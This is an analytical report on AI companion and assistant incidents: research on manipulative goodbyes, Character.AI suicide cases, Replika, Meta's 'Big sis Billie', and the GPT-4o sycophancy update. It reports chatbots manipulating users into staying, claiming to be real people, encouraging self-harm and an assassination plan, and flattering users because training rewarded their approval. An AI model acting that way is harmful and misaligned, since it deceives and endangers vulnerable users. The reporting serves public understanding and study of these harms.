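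Some of this pressure is more alarming than the rest. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. About 50 of the 1,000 replies from the five commercial apps used language of physical restraint or implied that the user needed permission to leave.

The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave each person one of six replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

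| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

Hinting at something more to say worked best, because it made people curious. The other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

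In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and judged the company behind it. Clinging and restraint made them more likely to say that they would quit the app and warn others. The hint did not, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. That rating partly qualifies what De Freitas told Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at noticing this tactic. A later summary of the research, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), says that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

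The experiments measured an extra minute or so of use among paid strangers. They don't show how repeated pressure affects a lonely person who has used a companion for months.

De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether anybody designed the pressure. They call it default behaviour because it appeared after only four exchanges, but they say it could come from optimising the model, from developers' prompts or from a side effect of tuning. They picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some clingy replies may have come from characters written to be clingy. Replika's 31% is harder to explain that way, because strangers don't write its companions. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave without pressuring them, but it is also a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time, so its good result could reflect its business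 model as much as its design.

### From causes to harms

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for tracing such behaviour from possible causes to a companion's traits, and from those traits to harms. The possible causes include commercial incentives, rushed product cycles, training data, and rewarding a model for the wrong goal, such as longer chats. The harms include lost autonomy, worse human relationships, deception and death.

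The paper works out four traits in detail and sketches fourteen more. One of the four is "high attachment anxiety", the neediness and jealousy behind many clingy farewells. An author might write it into a character, and Character.AI has one called "possessive boyfriend". A company might reward the model for keeping people in the chat, and that training might reinforce jealous replies. Or the model might pick up jealousy from the fiction and forum posts it was trained on. These could all look the same in a transcript, but jealousy is clearly part of the intended character only if an author wrote it in. If the reward produced it, the company meant to keep people chatting but may not have intended the jealousy.

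Under the framework, a companion harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. A better-designed alternative to a jealous companion, for example, might tell the user to enjoy an evening with friends. This comparison suits persona-design harm because it evaluates the design, whether or not the chatbot malfunctioned.

Two of the other traits concern endings. A relationship with a companion has no natural endpoint, so some users feel guilty about leaving, and the company can end it suddenly by closing the product. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of posts in five companion forums on Reddit, reports that no major platform has deliberately designed for the end of these relationships. A coder would find no harmful line to quote in such a case, because the fault is something the company left out.

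The fourth trait is a tendency to make people protective of the companion. Knox and colleagues fear that users might refuse to let anyone shut a companion down, even if they believed it was dangerous.

All of these arrows are hypotheses. The researchers gathered traits from incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and included any they found plausibly harmful. The framework is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it cannot establish what caused a particular incident.

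### What users gain

Companions also help some people. Knox and colleagues cite research by De Freitas and others in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, apparently because users felt heard. They also cite a study of 14 Replika users, who valued its emotional support, and work in which voice assistants helped autistic teenagers manage routines and practise conversation. A companion that is always available may be better than nothing for someone who cannot get mental health care or is ashamed to seek it.

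Some of this evidence comes from gentler products than commercial ones. In one of the loneliness studies, 314 people spent 15 minutes a day for a week talking to a GPT-4 companion that researchers had provided. A company that profits from long sessions has little reason to impose a fixed time limit like this one.

Results over longer periods are less encouraging. In a four-week experiment that Knox and colleagues summarise, people who used chatbots more each day were lonelier and more dependent on them. Knox and colleagues take this to show that heavy use can do the opposite of what companionship should do. But lonely people may turn to chatbots more, so the correlation cannot show which came first.

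The comfort does not seem to depend on pressure to stay. In the experiment on short and long chats, people who received the hint wrote many more messages than those who received a neutral farewell, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. A company could probably drop the tactic without making its companion less pleasant to talk to, though users would spend less time in the app.

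## Did the characters behave as designed in the Character.AI, Replika and Meta cases?

In the best-known companion cases, the chatbot often seems to have stayed in its role, but the text that defined the role is rarely public. Each case also happened only once, so it can't be repeated the way researchers testing a companion can repeat the same farewell 200 times. The surviving record is mostly messages that a family, a prosecutor or a reporter selected.

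### Sewell Setzer III and "Daenerys"

Sewell Setzer III, from Orlando, Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023, just after he turned 14. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Setzer had talked to many characters, but mostly ones based on *Game of Thrones*, especially the queen Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany.

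The public record does not establish who wrote this Daenerys. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, describes the site's characters as largely user-generated, so another user may well have written it. But the company also offers default characters, and Setzer made some himself. In a court filing attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), Garcia's lawyers wrote that he "created characters that produced sexually explicit exchanges", which doesn't settle whether Daenerys was one of them. If he wrote Daenerys, a 14-year-old set the disputed trait, and the design decision to examine would be the company's choice to let a child write and play out a romance.

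The character's definition may be hard to recover. Futurism later found that *Game of Thrones* characters had disappeared from the site, and the company confirmed that it had removed a group of characters for violating copyright law or its own policies. Without the definition, the main evidence of how the character was meant to behave is its name, which it shares with a famous fictional queen.

There is much more evidence of what Daenerys did. Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) describes months of romantic and sexual role-play. The character told Setzer it loved him and asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women.

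Its replies about suicide were inconsistent. When he first said he was thinking of killing himself, it answered, "And why the hell would you do something like that?" (Tubefilter, 2024). According to the lawyers, it later kept returning to the subject and asked whether he had a plan. When he said he was considering something but had doubts, it replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it."

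In his last messages, Setzer promised to come home to Dany, and the character asked him to come "as soon as possible, my love". When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it answered, "... please do, my sweet king", and he shot himself moments later.

The romance and the demand for fidelity fit a queen in love. The final exchange may fit too, because a character in a love story would naturally say yes when her partner offers to come home. Tubefilter points out that chatbots are poor at reading subtext, and this one objected when Setzer wrote plainly about suicide but not when he used a euphemism. The reply about his plan is harder to explain, because the earlier objection suggests that the character was not written to welcome suicide. That later reply may have been a departure from the design, but a few screenshots are not enough to establish that.

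Garcia's lawyers argued that what a character's author writes hardly matters, because the company's model can ignore it. Their tester created three characters to show this. "Beth Dutton", whose definition said she would never kiss anyone, kissed the tester after a few exchanges. "Maggie Lawson", who was supposed to refuse to tell stories, told one when first asked. "Clean Talker" was designed never to swear, but it listed curse words on request. In a second chat it was more reluctant but still supplied a few.

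All three are persona breakdowns. People looking for failures ran these tests, so the results don't show how often characters disobey their definitions. Still, a character's behavior is an unreliable guide to how it was defined. A character told never to kiss can start kissing, so a Daenerys character's romantic behavior does not prove that anyone wrote her to be romantic.

The chats are also incomplete evidence. Users can edit a character's replies, and some messages in Setzer's account are marked "edited". Lawyers for Garcia, his mother, could not tell whether the original messages were more or less harmful. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to see her son's final words because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

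No court has decided whether the character caused his death. When a federal judge let much of the case proceed in May 2025, she assumed Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. Character.AI's main defences were that the First Amendment protected the chats and that its app was not a product under product liability law. Neither defence depends on whether Daenerys malfunctioned. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 826*, Google and Character.AI disclosed a mediated settlement with the family on 7 January 2026, so no trial tested the evidence.

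The gaps in protection are clearer. Tubefilter reports that Setzer's first explicit message about suicide triggered no hotline referral or other crisis response. ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* notes that he was old enough to use the service under its own rules, though the company did not verify ages. Garcia's lawyers say that he mentioned his age in chats and that the sexual role-play continued anyway.

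### J.F. in Texas

J.F. was a 17-year-old autistic boy whose mother sued Character.AI in December 2024. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 863* summarises her allegations that the site's chatbots encouraged him to harm himself, defy his parents and consider violence. Over about six months he lost 20 pounds and withdrew from his family.

In the best-known exchange, J.F. complained that his parents limited his screen time. A character answered that it sometimes read about children who kill their parents after years of abuse and could understand a little why this happens. The reply reads as sympathy gone badly wrong, and it did not directly tell him to kill anyone. The headline "An AI companion suggested he kill his parents" summarizes the danger reasonably well, though it only loosely reflects what the character wrote.

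It is unknown whether the several characters in J.F.'s case behaved as designed, because news accounts quote their replies but not their definitions. A character written as a rebellious friend might be expected to take a teenager's side against his parents, but one written as a counsellor would be failing at its role if it did so. The model might also have agreed with J.F. because models tend to agree with their users, whatever character they are playing.

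His mother's account of his decline is also an allegation. It is stronger evidence that something was wrong than that the chatbots caused it.

### "R" and her three characters

The case of R, the 11-year-old girl discussed earlier, is clearer because the characters she chatted with, "Mafia Husband" and "School Bully", both behaved as their names suggest. The Beth Dutton test is a reason for some caution, because a model can add behaviour that an author never wanted. Still, the name "School Bully" suggests that its author did not intend a gentle character.

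R also acted out a suicide scenario with a third character, "Best Friend". Unlike the other two names, this one suggests a character who would presumably try to keep her safe. The public accounts give the subject of the role-play but less of what the character said, so they do not show whether it encouraged her, comforted her or just continued the scene. Two of the three characters seem to have been in role, but that does not justify the same verdict for the whole incident.

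According to the AI Incident Database, R began using the app in about June 2024. Her mother found the chats that August or September, after R had become withdrawn and had panic attacks, and went to the authorities. She contacted Character.AI in December 2024. The entry relies on a single news story. That story quotes the chats, so what the characters wrote is better established than how far they caused R's decline.

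In August 2024, Garcia's lawyers opened an account for a supposed 13-year-old and saw how little the filter behind the notices in R's chats could do. The site recommended a character called "CEO", which began a sexual role-play. The filter interrupted eight times, but the chatbot remained abusive.

### The Kentucky complaint

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026 in a complaint with many of the allegations blacked out. He filed an unredacted version on 7 October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports several of the newly visible examples, which the state says took place in 2025. One chatbot told a user who felt bad about their appearance that they were "ugly as hell". Others allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves.

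The most interesting example for judging whether a character behaved as designed is an email that a user sent to the company's help centre in March 2025. The user reported that a chatbot had become aggressive, written "Bro I don't care", mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves.

The word "become" suggests that the character changed, and a friendly character that turned on its user would be a good example of persona breakdown. But the character might have been designed as a bully and only started insulting the user after a few messages, or the user might have started a fight to see how it would react. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats the state cites are unclear, so a firm judgement isn't possible. The character's name, its definition and the messages before the insult would probably be enough to decide.

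If the email is genuine, a user had told the company about this kind of behaviour more than a year before the state made it public. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the filing, but has said it prioritises users' safety. Google said it had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. The filing does not give every user's age, but Kentucky alleges that at least some were children.

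Even a character's published description may not show how it was designed to behave. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls an investigation of characters devoted to suicide. Many were described in short biographies as skilled in "suicide prevention", but they drew users into role-plays that romanticised suicide. One took offence when the reporters said they wanted help from humans, and discouraged them from contacting a hotline.

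These characters broke persona if judged by their biographies alone. But an author who wanted a dark role-play could have added the reassuring words to the biography as cover and set up the intended scene in the greeting or the definition. A coder who read only the biography could then mistake a harmful design for a malfunction.

### What Character.AI changed

When Setzer was using Character.AI, it displayed a disclaimer in small type that read, "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" But the characters could contradict it. When the lawyers' 13-year-old test user asked "Mental Health Helper" whether it was a real doctor, it answered that it was a real person and "not a bot". A character written as a human helper arguably performs its role well by pretending to be human, so the correction has to come from outside the role.

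Character.AI changed its app's age rating from 12+ to 17+ in July 2024, before Garcia sued. Around the time of her lawsuit, it added a pop-up that directs some users to a suicide-prevention hotline, and it strengthened its disclaimer to say users should treat everything a character says as fiction. In December 2024, it announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers.

The company made its largest change a year later, on 24 November 2025, when it began to block users under 18 from chatting with its characters. This went further than the filter because it kept children out of open-ended chat whatever role a character was playing, but it depended on the company knowing who was under 18.

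These measures mostly limit who can talk to a character or what happens in an emergency. An adult could still talk to a character written as a coercive husband, and it could behave exactly as written. That may be acceptable in fiction for adults, but it means we can learn little from the changes about whether the earlier characters had malfunctioned.

The January 2026 settlements covered Garcia's case and lawsuits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Because the cases settled, the families' claims about the design would not go before a jury. Settling is not an admission that the characters were defective.

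On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company reorganise or sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs, and puts its debts at more than $50 million. The lawsuits may well have contributed, but the bankruptcy does not show that their claims were right.

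Disney opened with a bid of $20 million for only some of the assets. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set an auction for 1 December and a court hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. The company has said it will wind the platform down if nobody makes a suitable offer to keep it running. In that case, the public pages that show how its characters were written could disappear, which would make old incidents harder to judge.

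### Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages that month with a Replika companion called Sarai. It replied that it was impressed when he told it he was an assassin. When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise", and later assured him that he could do it.

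On Replika, the user chooses the companion's name and appearance and shapes it by talking to it, while the company supplies the model and the basic personality. Chail may have encouraged Sarai to play along with his fantasy, but Sarai was probably warm and agreeable from the start, since Replika advertised a companion that was "always on your side".

Sarai stayed in character, if excessively, if Replika was meant to be supportive, but not if it was meant to be a caring friend, who would have tried to stop the user. It is very unlikely that anyone at the company wanted a companion to approve of murder. More plausibly, the company designed for agreement and did not make an adequate exception for violence, which is a design problem even if the result was unintended.

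The messages are better established than most of those in the American cases, because prosecutors presented them in a criminal court. Chail pleaded guilty to charges that included an offence under the Treason Act. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years and ordered that he first stay in a psychiatric hospital. The judge found that his homicidal thoughts began before he became psychotic. Before he met Sarai, he had also applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family, so Sarai seems to have encouraged a plan that already existed. The court did not rule on whether Replika was defective.

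### Meta's "Big sis Billie"

Meta created "Big sis Billie" and launched the character in 2023 with the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner, presenting it as a loyal older sister who gave advice. The company later dropped its celebrity characters but kept a version of Billie on Facebook Messenger.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been talking to Meta's chatbot Billie. He had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. Billie flirted with him, insisted that it was real and invited him to visit, giving him a New York address and a door code. In March 2025 he hurried out to catch a train, fell and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. The chat carried a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but Billie's replies contradicted it.

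Flirting clearly departs from the role of a big sister, but Meta's internal rules for its chatbots allowed romantic role-play with adults. Reuters also obtained these rules, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules did not prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or proposing to meet a user. They even permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

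Billie therefore broke the persona that Meta advertised but stayed within the limits that Meta had set. Neither "persona breakdown" nor "persona-design harm" fully describes the case. Meta chose to permit such behaviour, but permission to flirt is different from an instruction to do it. Billie's private instructions might show whether it was told to flirt, but Meta has not published them.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It said the examples involving children were errors that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. It declined to comment on Wongbandue's death or on why its chatbots could claim to be real. Reuters found that Billie was still flirting with users four months after Wongbandue died. Later that August, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. This change would not have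 protected Wongbandue, who was 76.

### In role, but without a safeguard

A missing safeguard is often easier to establish than a departure from character, because it can be identified without seeing the character's hidden definition. R was two years too young for the service she was using. Setzer told a chatbot that he was thinking of suicide and got no hotline number. Sarai approved of an assassination, and Billie told a vulnerable man that it was real. A working guardrail could have interrupted each of these interactions without anyone first deciding whether the character was in role.

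A more consistent big sister would not have flirted with Wongbandue. A more consistent Daenerys might still have asked Setzer to come home.

Guardrails also have limits. A crisis message triggered by explicit words would probably have appeared when Setzer first mentioned suicide, but it could easily have missed the phrase "come home". It also would not have ended the romance that Setzer, who was 14, had come to depend on.

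## What about companions that change character and assistants that harm in character?

Incidents can be sorted by what kind of product the chatbot was and by whether it kept to the character its designer intended. These are separate facts, so there are four combinations. People often assume that assistants do harm by losing their character and companions do harm by keeping to a bad one, which covers only two of the four.

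| | Kept to the intended character | Left the intended character |
|---|---|---|
| **Companion** | "Mafia Husband" coerces a child | Replika's companions start rejecting their partners (disputed) |
| **General assistant** | ChatGPT flatters its users (disputed) | Qwen promises a user lifelong, exclusive company |

The usual contrast covers only "Mafia Husband" and Qwen. People dispute the Replika and ChatGPT entries because they disagree about what the designer intended or whose intention matters.

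Companions do sometimes leave their character in the plain sense. "Beth Dutton" did when she kissed a tester, though lawyers staged that test. The chatbot that had "become" aggressive, according to the email in the Kentucky complaint, may be another example, but nobody can check it. The evidence about Replika, where thousands of companions changed at once, is much better.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

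On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content in the app. Replika had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that used to join in now answered "let's change the subject".

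Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a user, Butterworth, who had spent three years with a Replika companion named Lily Rose and had "married" her in the app. In early February 2023, she began to rebuff him. Many users mourned, and PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reports their complaint that the company had "lobotomized" their companions. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forums posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let anyone who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

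In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied what users thought they had lost. Their central idea is identity discontinuity, the perception that a companion is no longer the same individual. They collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and compared those written before and after the change.

Before the change, users wrote an average of 24 positive posts and 23 negative ones a day. Afterwards, they wrote 60 positive and 141 negative. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, and posts containing phrases linked to mental-health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). Posts did not become more negative in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the change is the likely cause. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad.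 In 60 of them the writer was sad about changes to a Replika, and 40 writers felt that they had lost theirs altogether.

The mental health figure needs care because it starts from only four posts, and a forum in uproar attracts people who would not normally post. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) presents the fivefold rise as causal evidence, but De Freitas and colleagues say that the Reddit data cannot establish causation, and they ran an experiment to test for it.

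In one experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Half imagined that the companion stayed the same, and the others imagined that it turned cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Some people in each group also read that they could go back to the original companion. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn it.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
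| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The scores are out of 100. The option to go back helped people whose companion had turned cold, but they still mourned far more than people whose companion had never changed. The option slightly worried the second group, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference.

Improvements can have a similar effect. In another experiment with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 when its new abilities let it be in love with more than 600 other users at once. The updates were imagined, and people may predict their own grief badly. Still, the results make it easier to believe that the users on Reddit were grieving for a companion, not just annoyed about a missing feature.

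### Whose intention counts when a company changes a companion?

Lily Rose refused sex, as the company intended. By the definitions used here, her conduct fitted the intended character, and the harm came from a design decision. For Butterworth, the experience was much more like a breakdown, because Lily Rose had stopped behaving like the partner he knew.

Users can reasonably claim to be designers of their Replika, because subscribers could choose whether it was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. The company described the spouse option as "Exchange vows and roleplay married life". A customer who had paid for that could fairly say that a spouse who always changes the subject is no longer the character the company sold.

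However, if users' expectations set the standard, every unwelcome change counts as a breakdown. A "Mafia Husband" who stopped threatening people would count as broken if a user wanted the threats back. It seems better to keep judging breakdown by what the designer intended. By that standard, Lily Rose was in character both before and after her design changed, and a report can say separately that the change caused the harm.

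Replika probably made its limit on sexual content hurt more by delivering this guardrail as a line from the companion, so that Butterworth's Replika wife seemed to be rejecting him. A notice from the company could have blocked the same message without involving her. *Alignment Is Not Enough* also recounts an analysis of 582 Reddit posts by Laestadius and colleagues, in which users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions that they had to look after. Someone who feels this way may wonder what they did to upset the companion.

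Part of the episode may still have been persona breakdown. Free users never had access to erotic role-play, yet some also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. If they were right, the company probably changed more than it meant to.

### Chinese companions that disappeared

In July 2026, China began enforcing a policy that banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence", according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pulled their companion apps in response. By August, users were describing their grief to journalists.

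*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes one of them, Li Linlin, aged 24. She had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said, "but I still miss him."

Li's boyfriend belongs in neither column of the table, because the harm came from the withdrawal of the service. He did not turn cold or say anything cruel, and in her account he is the same person he always was, but she can no longer reach him. The design still matters, because losing a product hurts more after it has encouraged daily intimacy for two years. But the companies closed these apps to comply with a rule against emotional dependence, and the closures presumably hurt already dependent users most. A gradual closure with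 time for a last conversation might have spared them some of the pain.

### Were Replika's sexual messages a malfunction?

Some users mourned the loss of erotic role-play, while others complained of unsolicited sexual messages. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analyses roughly 800 user reviews reporting such behaviour by Replika. About 40% are too vague to sort into a specific pattern. The rest describe several problems, including poor memory and sexual role-play with minors.

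Much of this looks like malfunction. A companion that can't keep track of a conversation may continue a scene after the user has refused it, or miss signs that the user is a child. Some reviewers thought the chatbot had picked up crude language from other users. Repeatedly propositioning someone who has said no also contradicts the character Replika advertised, "the AI companion who cares".

The other explanation is commercial. Erotic role-play required a subscription that cost $19.99 a month and also let users make the companion a partner or spouse. A companion that flirts with a free user advertises what the subscription includes. On this reading, the advances are a sales technique, or at least a habit that the company had little financial reason to remove. There was certainly demand. Artem Rodichev, who used to run AI at Replika, said in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with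 reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common.

The reviews show that people received unwanted advances, which fits either explanation. A price list shows that the company could profit from an advance, but not that anybody designed one. It would help to know whether free users received more advances than subscribers, and how often an advance ended in an offer to subscribe. Internal messages about why the company tolerated the behaviour would help more.

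Both explanations can also be true of the same message. Replika's company clearly intended some companions to be sexual, since it sold the feature and later gave it back to existing users. It is much less likely that anyone wanted companions to ignore a refusal or pursue children. The relationship setting offers a partial test. A sexual message from a "spouse" is in character, at least until the user objects, but one from a "sibling" or "mentor" is not.

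### The update that made ChatGPT flattering

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised them too much. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". AI researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good judgement. The update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

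The flattery came from training rather than persona drift. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

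An invented example shows how this can change a model's manner. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives them 4 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, even though the scores from each signal are the same. OpenAI believes that something like this happened, and that several changes that each looked beneficial together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

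OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its explanation supports the view that the flattery was an accident. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company's pre-launch checks did not test for it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it designed the default personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful of different values and experience", and that such qualities can have unintended side effects. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer later called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", which suggests that the model was not behaving as its makers wished.

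The case for a design choice rests on how OpenAI picked this version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers made many candidates for the update and tested the best few on some of ChatGPT's users. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

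In its own account, OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. It admits that launching on the basis of users' approval was "the wrong call". It omits the rate at which users returned, which is the most awkward detail in the reporting. Choosing a model because people like its answers could be an honest mistake about quality, but choosing it partly because they come back every day gives the company a stake in the behaviour that worried its testers.

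OpenAI's response makes it harder to believe that the sycophancy was entirely accidental. The company replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included GG. But OpenAI kept GG as the default because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and the company did not want to lose those gains.

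On this evidence, the flattery probably began as an unintended result of training. OpenAI was reckless to release HH after people whose job was to judge ChatGPT's tone had objected, but the release doesn't show that the company wanted a flatterer. Keeping GG was closer to a design choice, because OpenAI then knew about the trait and accepted it in exchange for something else. Accepting a trait is still weaker than intending it, and OpenAI was working on tests to detect sycophancy at the same time. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating.

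So the same manner can be a breakdown in April and something close to a chosen feature in May. Anyone who classifies an incident from that spring needs to know its date and decide whether the Model Spec or the company's actual choices are better evidence of what the company intended. The Spec suggests a breakdown throughout, while the company's choices increasingly suggest design.

### The death of Adam Raine

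Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. He may have talked to GG in his last weeks, but most of his conversations were with earlier versions of GPT-4o.

His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant within a few months. When he said that he was close only to it and his brother, it answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". It discussed methods of suicide with him from January and later commented on his preparations. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the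 first place where someone actually sees you." Five days before he died, it offered to draft a suicide note.

The parents argue that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". They point to its flattering manner, memory of personal details, humanlike mannerisms and tendency to prolong conversations. Their most specific evidence is a set of instructions that they say OpenAI wrote in May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o. Earlier versions of ChatGPT had refused to discuss self-harm. According to the parents, the new instructions told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". The instructions also told it not to encourage or enable self-harm.

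If the parents quote these instructions fairly, ChatGPT followed them when it stayed with Adam and listened, but violated them when it helped him plan. The parents say the instructions contradicted each other, since a chatbot that must never leave the subject can easily reinforce it. That is a serious criticism of the design, and it holds even if every harmful reply departed from the design. But the change also had reasonable grounds, as a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling dismissed.

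OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same month as the lawsuit, describes a failure of safeguards. It says that OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to provide self-harm instructions, but acknowledges that its systems sometimes "did not behave as intended". A model may give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards, which OpenAI calls a "breakdown". The post does not discuss Adam's case by name. The failure it describes resembles the slide towards companionship that researchers have produced in experiments, except that here a safeguard fails.

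In its November 2025 court filing, OpenAI focused more on Adam himself. It said that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) adds that the company blamed "misuse" and cited terms that bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as quoted in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

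The 100 referrals are important, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the thousands of chats the parents describe mentioned suicide. A coder would also want to know whether the referrals became rarer over the months. If they did, that would fit well with OpenAI's account of safeguards that weaken over time. If ChatGPT kept offering hotline numbers to the end while also helping him plan, the problem would be more in how the product combined the two.

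The full transcripts could answer this. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family had quoted only selected portions, and that OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. The many lawsuits that followed the Raine case have since been coordinated in California, and families were still pressing their claims in San Francisco in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general have also sued the company.

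### What the type of product leaves open

Knowing whether an incident involved a companion or an assistant helps us guess how it happened, but it can't replace evidence of what the designer intended. Replika's companions could harm a user by rejecting him as the company wanted them to, or by making advances that the company may never have wanted. ChatGPT's manner in 2025 was partly an accident of training and partly something OpenAI chose to accept.

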